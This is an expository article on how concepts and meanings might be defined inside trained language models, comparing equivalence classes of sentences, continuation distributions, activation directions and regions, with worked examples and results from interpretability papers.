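# What a Concept or Meaning Is Inside a Trained Language Model

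## What could count as a concept inside a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Training adjusts its internal numbers, billions of them in current models, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Researchers often write that a model has a concept of a dog, of the colour red or of refusing a request. But the model computes only lists of numbers between the input text and the output probabilities. Such a claim must therefore refer to something about those numbers, or about the texts that produce them, and researchers have not agreed on what it refers to.

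Older disciplines have no standard definition of "concept" either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use the word for internal representations such as images and stereotypes, while logicians use it for sets of real and possible objects and for functions over those sets. Both uses also appear in research on language models, sometimes in the same paper.

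### From a sentence to a prediction

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. When it processes the sentence "The door is open.", it first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the directions that researchers find inside models. Common words usually get one token each, so this sentence probably becomes five tokens, counting the full stop.

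Each token then selects a row from a learned table. The row is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the model passes it through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it:

new activation = old activation + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Each activation is a point in activation space, the space of all possible activations at that layer. This space has one axis per number, so in Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 axes.

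Attention carries information from one token to another. At "open", the model compares the activation there with the activations at "The", "door", "is" and "open" itself, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a mix of the four using those weights. It does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. It stretches the activation into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to the entries and compresses the list again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mostly moving and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts. Since every component adds to what is already there, the activation at any layer is the original row plus the sum of all contributions so far.

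Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so the activations at "The", "door" and "is" would be the same if the next word were "shut". The activations for the two sentences can differ only from the fourth token onward. Researchers who want one activation to represent a whole sentence therefore often use the one at its last token.

After the last layer the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives 128,256 scores. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step in one line, where *h* is the final activation, LN the rescaling and *W* the matrix:

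p(next token | text so far) = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*))

One more rule extends this from single tokens to whole texts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it as a chain of multiplications:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A text's continuation distribution is the set of probabilities the model gives to all the texts that could follow it. We get the distribution for "The door is open." by applying the rule to every text that could follow that sentence.

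One short sentence of five tokens produces 165 activations, counting each token's initial row and its activation at each of 32 layers. Together they contain 675,840 numbers. These figures vary considerably between models and don't track overall size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly fifteen times as many adjustable numbers as Llama-3.1-8B, but its activations are shorter, with 2,880 numbers at each of 36 layers, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). Its vocabulary is larger, at 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a trajectory. The model turns a string of discrete symbols into a path through a continuous space, then turns the end of the path back into probabilities over symbols. A concept could be a property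 of the strings or of the path.

### Vehicle and content

A map is ink on paper, and it represents a territory. Philosophers call the ink the vehicle and the territory the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. The vehicle is whatever part of the network has the function of carrying information, perhaps a single number in an activation or a direction in activation space. The content is what that information is about, such as a dog, a curve, or the language of the input.

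The distinction is needed because researchers use "feature", their preferred word, for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper on image models by Chris Olah and colleagues. In one place, features are things inside the network that weights connect, while in another they are "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the dog.

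"Concept" is also defined in different ways. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can recognise as the same across different contexts, and that need not have a natural description in human terms. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern the model has learned, so a pattern nobody can describe would not qualify. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a definition from logic, in which a concept is a set of sentences paired with a set of objects, and each set determines the other. The word "red" and all the red things would be such a pair. This definition does not refer to any part of a network.

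An account of representation also has to explain what gives a vehicle its particular content. Causes alone don't determine this, because an activation has many of them. The activation at the full stop of "The door is open." is caused by a sentence that is about an open door, but is also in English, five tokens long and free of negation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on a line of philosophy in which content depends on both what produces a state and what the system is set up to do with it. Williams and colleagues list further options, including a vehicle's relations to other vehicles. It is disputed whether any of these would give a language model genuine meaning, given that it has only ever dealt with text.

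### Eight sentences about a door

A small example lets us compare definitions on the same material. Suppose a door is always either open or shut, and a source of text produces one of eight equally likely sentences.

| | True when the door is open | True when the door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| English, affirmative | The door is open. | The door is shut. |
| English, negative | The door is not shut. | The door is not open. |
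| French, affirmative | La porte est ouverte. | La porte est fermée. |
| French, negative | La porte n'est pas fermée. | La porte n'est pas ouverte. |

Which of these sentences count as the same depends on how they are compared. They form two groups of four by truth (the columns of the table) and two different groups of four by language (the upper and lower halves). Grouping them by affirmative or negative wording gives another pair, each with sentences from both columns and both halves. Individual words are a poor guide to truth, because "open" occurs in both columns.

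All three ways of sorting rest on an equivalence relation, a "counts as the same as" relation that meets three conditions. Every item counts as the same as itself; if *a* counts as the same as *b*, then *b* counts as the same as *a*; and if *a* counts as the same as *b* and *b* counts as the same as *c*, then *a* counts as the same as *c*. An equivalence class contains an item and everything that counts as the same as it. The classes form a partition, which means that every item belongs to exactly one class. Conversely, any partition defines an equivalence relation, "is in the same class as".

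Many natural-sounding relations are not transitive. One example is "differs by at most one word". "The door is open." differs by one word from "The door is shut.", which differs by one word from "The door is not shut.", but the first and last sentences differ by two. Similarity and practical tests of sameness often fail in the same way. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced a method for sorting a model's answers by meaning, acknowledges that its automatic test sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent. Strictly, this means there is no unique way to sort the answers into classes. The paper reports that this seldom matters in practice because most cases are clear cut.

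Many different relations meet the three conditions. Eight items can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, from a single class of eight to eight classes of one, and none is mathematically better than another. Researchers choose among them according to what they want to study. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares activations between models using five relations. It groups sentences by shared meaning, syntax, scenario (with different people or things in it), surrounding discourse or task. "The door is open." belongs with "The soup is cold." under the syntactic relation, because they have the same grammatical form, and with "The door is not shut." under the relation of meaning.

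A model's activations seem to support sorting sentences both by truth and by language, so whoever is studying the model still has to choose between the two. There is some evidence that models separate what a text is about from the language it is in. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, discussed below, found this by experiment, and *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that language-specific information passes into a more abstract shared form in fairly early layers and turns back into particular words only in the last ones. If so, the English and French sentences about an open door might lie close together halfway through the model and far apart at the end, where the next word has to be in one language. But some information about the language remains in the layers between. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific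 Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found components specific to French at several depths, for verb endings and function words in earlier layers and for sentence structure in later ones.

### Four candidates

There are four main proposals for what a concept or a meaning is in such a system:

- A class of sentences: a meaning is the set of all sentences that some equivalence relation counts as the same, as Soatto and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define it.
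- A continuation distribution: the meaning of a text is the set of probabilities that the model gives to everything that could follow it.
- A direction: a concept is a line in activation space along which one attribute varies, for instance from shut to open.
- A region: a concept is a bounded or fuzzy part of activation space that its instances occupy, much as in the "conceptual spaces" that Peter Gärdenfors proposed for human thought.

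Classes of sentences and distributions over continuations are built from text, while directions and regions are parts of the network that might carry a concept. These accounts can be compatible, because each can give a way of grouping sentences. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a class of sentences can be represented by the distribution over its possible continuations. A direction also groups sentences if we treat those whose activations lie equally far along it as the same. Regions partition sentences if they have sharp edges and fill the space, though fuzzy or overlapping regions do not. Much of the disagreement is about which of these methods group sentences the same way.

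### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Most of the evidence comes from three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute off a model's activations. For the door, one would collect the activation at each full stop, label it open or shut, and look for a weighted sum of its 4,096 numbers that is positive for one label and negative for the other. With only eight sentences, finding one would be worthless as evidence, because with so few points in so large a space, some weighted sum almost always fits any labelling, even a random one. A probe therefore has to work on sentences it wasn't trained on, and Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing it with a second probe trained on random labels.

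Probes find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here the *d*s are the directions and the *z*s measure how strongly each is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the *z*s, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions; at eight times, Llama-3.1-8B would get 32,768 directions. People, or other models, then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and guess a suitable name for it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of the method, warns that a direction that can be labelled may not match a concept people use, and that the label may miss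 what the direction does in the computation.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and observe how its output changes. They can add a direction, subtract it, or paste in an activation from another text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) applied the pasting method to attention heads that appear to copy the meanings of words. It recorded the output of these heads while a model translated from Spanish to Italian, then pasted it into a run on a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. This showed that the pasted output carried the word's meaning but did not determine the language of the answer, which a probe could not have established.

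What these results show depends on how one defines a concept. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, allow the conclusion that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. They define a feature in purely geometric terms, as a subspace of the representation space. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also influence what the model does, so the same structure can count as a feature in one paper and not in the other. Whether a concept has been removed also depends on the definition. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to the English door sentences alone and subtracts its direction from every activation. If the concept is that direction, the researcher has removed it. If the concept is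 the class of four sentences that are true when the door is open, the subtraction may not have affected the French half. If the concept is defined by the continuation distribution, the researcher has to check whether the model's predictions changed even for English. They may not have, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place.

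## Can a meaning be a class of equivalent sentences?

In *Taming AI Bots*, Stefano Soatto, Paulo Tabuada, Pratik Chaudhari and Tian Yu Liu define a meaning as an equivalence class of sentences. For example, "The door is open" and "La porte n'est pas fermée" share no words but describe the same state of the door. People express a meaning in a sentence and can explain it only with more sentences, none of which is the standard version. Soatto and his coauthors argue that the relation among all these sentences therefore defines the meaning.

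### From sentences to vectors to classes

The definition needs a discriminant, a function φ that turns each sentence *x* into a vector of *K* numbers. A classifier then uses the vector to put the sentence in a class. A simple classifier looks for the largest number, and two sentences count as the same if their largest numbers are in the same position. The meaning of *x* is everything that counts as the same as *x*:

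[*x*] = {*x′* : *x′* ~ *x*}

A made-up discriminant might give each sentence two numbers, one for how strongly the sentence suggests that the door is open and one for how strongly it suggests that the door is shut. The scores might be (5, 1) for "The door is open.", (3, 2) for "The door is not shut." and (0, 4) for "La porte est fermée." If the discriminant scores all eight door sentences correctly, the classifier partitions them by truth into two classes of four, Open and Shut.

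Each sentence gets exactly one label unless there is a tie, so "has the same label as" is an equivalence relation. Only complete sentences have meanings on this definition. An incomplete sentence such as "The door is" has at most a provisional meaning, and single words have none.

Which sentences share a meaning depends on the choice of φ. A discriminant that scored sentences for being English or French would also fit the definition, and "The door is open." would then mean the same as "The door is shut." because both are English.

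### Why the grouping has to come from outside

Soatto and colleagues accept this consequence. They hold that people attribute meaning to text, and that the text alone cannot supply it. They compare text with a photograph of a chair, which contains only pixels. A robot in the room could test whether there is a chair by trying to sit on it. A reader has no such test for a sentence, because its source is the writer's brain, which the reader cannot inspect, and anything the writer adds is another sentence. Someone therefore has to group the sentences, and in practice the people who label, score or rank them do this.

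From this they conclude that a pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict the next token, contains no meanings. Its discriminant is the list of log-probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens, so *K* is the size of the vocabulary. There is nothing to predict after the special token that marks the end of a sentence, so training doesn't require the model to sort complete sentences. The same network can acquire meanings through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, if people have labelled them.

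The step about the end of a sentence is weak, because in a novel or on a web page another sentence usually follows "The door is open.", and the model has to predict that one too. A year later, the same research group took a different view in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, which allows that pre-trained models represent meanings, as classes of unfinished texts with the same continuation distribution. The paper also replaces the largest-number rule with a stricter one, under which the meaning of a text is the set of all texts that φ maps to exactly the same vector.

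### Why meanings do not add up

The set of these classes is called a quotient space. For the door sentences sorted by truth, it has two members, Open and Shut. The vectors are in a Euclidean space with one axis per token, where one can add and scale them. Soatto and colleagues point out that the meanings still don't form a linear subspace of that space, and that the vector for a two-token text is generally not the sum of the vectors for its tokens.

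In the two-number discriminant, "Open plus Shut" has no definite answer because the result depends on which vectors are added. The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) both belong to Open, and (0, 2) belongs to Shut. Adding (0, 2) to (3, 0) gives (3, 2), which is in Open, but adding it to (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which is in Shut.

*Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) proves that an operation on texts carries over to classes exactly when it always takes members of the same class to results that share a class. Translation into French passes this test for truth classes. Deleting the negation fails it. "The door is open." and "The door is not shut." belong to the same truth class, but the deletion leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into "The door is shut." In such a case the paper recommends revising the classes, because they have dropped a distinction that the operation depends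 on, here the one between affirmative and negative wording.

A quotient space can have a useful structure without being linear. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025), a formal model of speakers with different languages, treats two sentences as equivalent when each implies the other. "And", "or" and "not" then apply to whole classes and obey the usual laws of logic. The door example has four classes: Open, Shut, a class for sentences that are always true ("The door is open or shut") and a class for contradictions.

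Soatto and colleagues also see no reason to expect a flat boundary to separate one meaning from another in the space of vectors. But such a boundary can exist even when addition fails. In the two-number example, the line where the two numbers are equal separates Open from Shut.

### A test from 2023

Soatto and colleagues tested whether pre-trained models lack meanings by asking them which of two replies people had preferred. They used six datasets of human judgements, put two solved examples in each prompt, and repeated the test with 20 random choices of examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the datasets. "Chance" is the score for always giving the same answer, and the reward model is a separate network that others had trained on many human preferences.

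| | Chance | LLaMA-7B (pre-trained) | Alpaca-7B (fine-tuned) | Vicuna-13B (fine-tuned) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful reply | 50.3 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 71.4 |
| Less harmful reply | 51.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 72.0 |
| Better answer to a web question | 57.3 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 64.1 | 76.7 |

They read these results as support for their view, describing the pre-trained models as only marginally better than chance. That description fits the harmlessness results, but on helpfulness LLaMA-7B scored about halfway between chance and the reward model. Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, scored slightly lower than LLaMA-7B on helpfulness. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 scored much higher, with 75.0% on helpfulness and 60.5% on harmlessness, but it was also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Scores also varied widely with the choice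 of the two examples.

Preferences probably don't test this theory of meaning. "Is less harmful than" is a ranking, and it is not an equivalence relation because no reply is less harmful than itself. A model could recognise every paraphrase and still fail to predict which replies people like. It could also predict preferences from tone or length without detecting when two replies mean the same thing. A direct test would check whether φ puts paraphrases in the same class and sentences with different meanings in different classes.

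The harmlessness data have their own problems, which *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined. Anthropic, which collected the data, gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm and asked them only to compare two replies. An audit of about 4,200 preferred replies found that 11.8% were acceptable, 44.5% were failures such as nonsense or a repetition of the question, and 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. A model with a sound grasp of harm might do badly on such data, although the reward model's 72% shows that there was still some pattern to learn.

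### Later models

Pre-trained models from 2024 did no better when researchers simply asked them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that pre-trained Llama 3 models were often no better than guessing at judging truth, mathematical correctness, or helpfulness and harmlessness, even with a carefully tuned prompt. They then had the model label a whole set of examples together. Their algorithm searches for the labels that maximise

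*U* = α · Σ log P(label *i* | example *i*, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which tends to happen when the labels all follow one concept. The second term counts violations of simple rules, for instance that A and B cannot each be better than the other.

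The researchers fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced, using no human labels at any stage. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it then agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on crowdworkers' labels. So a pre-trained model can contain a grouping that matches human judgement even when it answers direct questions no better than chance, and a chance score like LLaMA-7B's on harmlessness is poor evidence that the model lacks such a grouping.

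Soatto and colleagues had warned that without outside ground truth, a model learning from its own output would only be regularising itself, or smoothing what it already had. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods are a form of regularisation, since they favour labels that are short to describe given the pre-trained model. They work because the model already absorbed the relevant information from human writing. On this account, Soatto and colleagues were right about the mechanism, but they underestimated how much useful information the model already had.

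People still chose the concept by putting the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" in the prompt. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which poem was better, the method did no better than guessing.

Even naming the concept may not be enough. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods that use no labels for the task itself on Llama 3.1 8B, using public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a separate test on mathematics problems, adding a remark that some character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods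 by more than ten percentage points, while changing the tense mostly lowered it by less than two. A pre-trained model seems to hold many partitions of the same texts, some much easier to extract than others. Soatto and colleagues were therefore partly right, in that something besides the text has to pick out the partition a person wants. Formal proofs address the separate question of whether text alone could determine which sentences are equivalent.

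### Classes defined by the model's own behaviour

Researchers can also leave the grouping to the model and ask which inputs it treats alike. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, define two inputs as equivalent as follows:

*x* ≡ *x′* if and only if ρ(*f*(*x*; *c*)) = ρ(*f*(*x′*; *c*)) for every context *c* in Γ

Here *f* is a computation the researcher chooses to study, such as answering a question about a sentence. Γ is a set of contexts, which could be several different questions. The function ρ keeps only the part of the result that matters, perhaps the answer without the model's confidence in it. Park and Choi call the resulting classes computation-relative types. These types depend on *f*, Γ and the model's parameters, so further training can change them. Park and Choi say explicitly that they are not intrinsic categories of meaning.

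Suppose Γ contains only the question "Can someone walk through?", and the model answers it correctly for every door sentence. The types are then the two truth classes. Adding more contexts to Γ can split these types but never merge them. Adding "Which language is this?" gives four types of two sentences each. Adding "How many words are there?" as well separates affirmative from negative wording, so each sentence has its own type.

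Park and Choi also propose a mechanism. They borrow the word "lifted" from a technique in probabilistic reasoning that does one calculation for a whole group of interchangeable individuals. Given three penguins and three eagles, it does two calculations instead of six. If one penguin turns out to be injured, and injury matters to the question, the technique splits the penguins into two groups. The hypothesis is that language models do something similar with reusable internal components, or lifted states. For an input with internal representation *q*, a lifted state contributes

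σ(*z* · *q*) *v*

to the activation. The vector *z* acts as a filter, σ turns the match between *z* and *q* into a strength, and *v* is what every input that passes the filter receives. If two inputs activate a lifted state equally before and after training, then training changes its contribution to both by exactly the same amount. To treat them differently, the model must change how they pass the filter or compensate with some other component.

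The experiment taught models a rule and then an exception. The inputs were whole numbers up to 1,000, and the labels "positive" and "negative" were unrelated to arithmetic sign.

| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers not divisible by 3, 4 or 5 | positive (8 examples) | positive (8) |
| Odd multiples of 3, but not of 5 | negative (16) | negative (8) |
| Odd multiples of 5, but not of 3 | positive (8) | positive (8) |
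| Multiples of 4, but not of 5 | none | negative (8) |

A model that learns "even numbers are positive" in the first stage should extend the rule to multiples of 4, which it hasn't seen. The second stage contradicts the rule for multiples of 4 and repeats examples of everything else. If the model uses one lifted state for all even numbers, correcting the multiples of 4 should also disturb the other even numbers. Odd multiples of 5 are the control because they have the same label as those other even numbers but no part in the exception.

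Park and Choi ran this on seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using five random samples of training examples. The models generally extended the rule to multiples of 4 and then learned the exception quickly. As they did so, their accuracy on the other even numbers fell, even though the training data still included correct examples of them. It then partly recovered. The control group's accuracy usually fell less, and for Gemma-3-12B it rose under full fine-tuning. The pattern was similar when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of changing the parameters.

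By the end of training, average accuracy over the four groups was between 75.6% and 83.7% when all the parameters were adjusted. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and uses less compute, it was between 65.4% and 90.4%. In 13 of 14 comparisons, learning the rule before the exception gave a better final result than training on all four groups from the start. The temporary drop therefore seems to be a side effect of reorganising, and an overly broad first grouping can be a useful step towards a finer one.

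This is fair evidence that related inputs change together, but weaker evidence for lifted states. About a third of multiples of 4 are also multiples of 3, so either label is defensible for those numbers after the first stage. Park and Choi defined the groups by arithmetic and measured average accuracy on each. They did not check whether a model gave identical results for every member of a group, which their definition of a type requires. They also compared activation patterns in five models. During the first stage, the patterns for multiples of 4 and for other even numbers moved apart, though by less than those of unrelated groups. The two became relatively less close once training on the exception began. This is consistent with a shared component, but Park and Choi did not intervene on one, and they acknowledge that the causal basis of lifted states is still an open question.

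### Similarity is not sameness

An advantage of Park and Choi's definition is that equality of results is transitive, whereas similarity is not. Researchers often compare two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that two sentences count as the same when the cosine is at least 0.8, and that three sentences have vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The sentence at 30 degrees means the same as each of the others, because the cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.87. But those two differ in meaning from each other, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The relation therefore doesn't divide the sentences into classes, so it gives no meanings on this definition.

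One repair is to merge all sentences connected by a chain of similar pairs. With enough sentences, this can put opposite vectors in the same class. For example, twelve vectors spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle would all merge. Another repair is to assign each sentence to the nearest of several prototypes, which gives a partition with arbitrary boundaries. With prototypes at 0 and 60 degrees, vectors at 29 and 31 degrees fall into different classes, while vectors at 31 and 89 degrees share one. Soatto and colleagues mention a threshold as an alternative way to assign sentences to classes, and they derive an equivalence relation only where the classes are mutually exclusive.

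### How fine should the classes be?

The largest-number rule allows at most one class per position in the vector. With the next-token scores of Llama-3.1-8B, it would give at most 128,256 meanings for all possible sentences, and any sentences with the same most likely next token would share a meaning. The later rule, that the whole vector must match, is probably too strict. Two differently worded sentences would have to agree on all 128,256 numbers, so almost every sentence would have its own meaning.

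One response is to group sentences at several levels. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) groups strings by meaning, then groups the meanings by the best action to take. For someone who wants to leave the room, the eight door sentences become two meanings and then two actions, "walk through" and "open the door first". For someone who is staying, both meanings lead to the same action. The scheme requires all sentences with the same meaning to call for the same action, which is not always true. A clerk filing the sentences by language would need to treat "The door is open." and "La porte est ouverte." differently, so the truth classes would be too coarse.

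*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats two observations as having the same meaning if an agent with limited resources cannot tell them apart by intervening in the world. This sets a principled level of detail for a particular agent, but a more capable agent could draw finer distinctions, which would change the meanings.

Even when people agree on the level of detail, they may disagree about the classes. Soatto and colleagues measured disagreement in four of the preference datasets by the entropy of the votes on each pair of replies, which is 0 bits for a unanimous vote and 1 bit for an even split. The averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 bits, about the entropy of a three-to-one vote. They conclude that meanings may have to be distributions over equivalence classes instead of single classes.

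Even when each annotator sorts sentences into valid classes, the majority's judgments may not form classes, because they may not be transitive. Suppose three annotators sort the sentences "The door is open.", "The door is ajar." and "The door is nearly shut." Anna groups "open" with "ajar", Ben groups "ajar" with "nearly shut", and Carla groups all three because none describes a shut door. A majority equates "open" with "ajar" and "ajar" with "nearly shut", but only Carla equates "open" with "nearly shut". A distribution avoids this contradiction by keeping all three partitions, each with probability one third. "Open" and "ajar" then mean the same with probability two thirds, and neither has a single class as its meaning.

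## Is the meaning of a text the set of texts that could follow it?

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed what is now called the distributional hypothesis, that expressions used in similar ways have similar meanings. "Open" and "ajar" both appear near "door" and "window", while "open" and "seventeen" share few contexts. The idea is hard to apply to whole sentences because most occur too rarely for anyone to collect their contexts. A language model solves this problem for the text that comes after a sentence, since it gives a probability to every possible continuation, even if the sentence is rare. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed that a sentence's meaning to the model is the pattern of its possible continuations.

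### Strings that no continuation can separate

The theory of formal languages has an exact version of this idea. A formal language is any set of strings, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, rests on a relation between prefixes, the beginnings of strings. For a language *L*:

*x* ~ *x′* if and only if, for every continuation *w*, *xw* is in *L* exactly when *x′w* is in *L*

Let *L* be the set of strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. The strings "b" and "abba" are both in *L*, since they have zero and two a's. Adding "a" takes both out of *L*, and adding "aba" leaves both in. Whatever string *w* we add, the result is in *L* exactly when *w* has an even number of a's, so no continuation separates the two. By the same reasoning, nothing separates "a" from "bab". But "b" and "a" differ even if we add nothing, because "b" is in *L* and "a" is not. So there are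 two classes of prefixes, those with an even number of a's and those with an odd number.

By the theorem, if a language has finitely many classes, the smallest machine that recognises it has exactly one state for each class. Here the machine switches between its two states at every a and stays in the same state at every b. Even after a million letters, it stores only one bit. Each state records only what matters about the past for the rest of the string. Park and Choi took this way of defining states as a precedent for their computation-relative types.

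These classes follow from the language and the rule that strings are grouped by what can follow them, so nobody has to label any strings. Soatto and colleagues, by contrast, argued that people must supply the grouping that defines meanings. To apply the rule to a language model, we replace "is in *L*" with a probability.

### Scoring the continuations

For a text *s* and a continuation *t* of *m* tokens, Liu and colleagues define a score:

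*M*(*t* | *s*) = [P(*t*₁ | *s*) · P(*t*₂ | *s*, *t*₁) · … · P(*tₘ* | *s*, *t*₁, …, *tₘ*₋₁)]^(1/*m*)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Taking the *m*-th root keeps long continuations from scoring low just because they are long. If "Come in" has two tokens, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 after "The door is open.", its score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The meaning of *s* is the function that gives every possible continuation its score. The scores don't sum to one, so this function is not strictly a continuation distribution, but raising each score to the power *m* recovers the probability. Two texts therefore have the same scores exactly when they have the same continuation distribution.

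The distance between two texts *u* and *v* is the average of

|log *M*(*t* | *u*) − log *M*(*t* | *v*)|

over continuations *t*, half of them drawn from *u* and half from *v*. If "Come in" scores 0.6 after "The door is open." and 0.3 after "The door is shut.", it contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

Nobody can average over all possible texts, so the method takes samples:

1. Have the model write 20 continuations of *u* and 20 of *v*, each stopping at 20 tokens or at an end-of-text token.
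2. Score all 40 continuations as continuations of *u*, and again as continuations of *v*.
3. Average the 40 absolute differences between the log scores.

The probability of *v* as a continuation of *u* would be a simpler measure, but a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing, because people seldom follow a sentence with its own paraphrase, and a likely next sentence usually adds something new.

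### What it achieved in 2023

The main test used seven datasets of text pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table gives the average rank correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
| Probability of one sentence given the other, Falcon-7B | 47.5 |
| Probability of the two sentences together, Falcon-7B | 33.5 |
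| Next-token distribution alone, Falcon-7B | 22.4 |
| Best encoder without special training (ST5, 11 billion parameters) | 58.0 |
| SimCSE-BERT, an encoder trained by contrast | 76.3 |

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a single vector, and contrastive training moves the vectors of related sentences closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart. SimCSE-BERT was therefore trained for a task close to the test, while Falcon-7B was trained only to predict text. The next-token distribution scored low. A word such as "The" is likely to start the next sentence whatever came before, so a single token reveals little about the preceding text. Larger models did better up to a point. GPT-2 scored 49.3 and GPT-2-XL 56.5, but LLaMA-33B scored only 66.6, barely above the much smaller Falcon-7B.

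A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two sentences entails the other. To find the direction, Liu and colleagues take the smaller of the two scores for each continuation, which gives a kind of overlap between *u* and *v*. If the overlap is closer to *v*'s scores than to *u*'s, they conclude that *u* entails *v*. Their example is "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking", which entails "A dog is barking". Anything that follows logically from the second sentence also follows from the first, so "Therefore, I can't sleep" can come after either. This need not hold for the many continuations that aren't consequences. "The dog's name is Spot", for example, can follow the general sentence but hardly the one about Cody. With LLaMA-13B, the test was right about the direction for 63.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

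A single word has text on both sides, so Liu and colleagues score it by how well it fits between a left and a right context, which is closer to what Harris had in mind. Because a language model can only generate text forwards, they took these contexts from Wikipedia, using up to 100 paragraphs per word. On 166 pairs such as "puppy" and "dog", comparing the scores identified the more general word 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the model.

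### Later methods that use generated text

Researchers have since used generated text in other ways to represent an input. *GenEOL* (2024) has a model generate variants of a sentence that keep its meaning, and uses them to improve the sentence's vector. It beat the previous best training-free method by an average of 1.8 to 3.9 points, depending on the model. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) adds trainable tokens to the end of an input and trains them to compress the model's own response into a vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On a large benchmark for text vectors, it scored higher than any other self-supervised method and 8.8% higher than the model that guided its training.

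The most direct evidence that continuations bring out content comes from Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and averaged its final-layer activations over the 128 tokens it wrote in reply. They then tested whether captions with similar activations belonged to pictures that an image model also treated as similar. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical patterns of similarity, the generated tokens scored 0.410 and the prompt tokens 0.184. The score hardly changed when random sampling produced different wording, and the average over all tokens scored higher than any single token.

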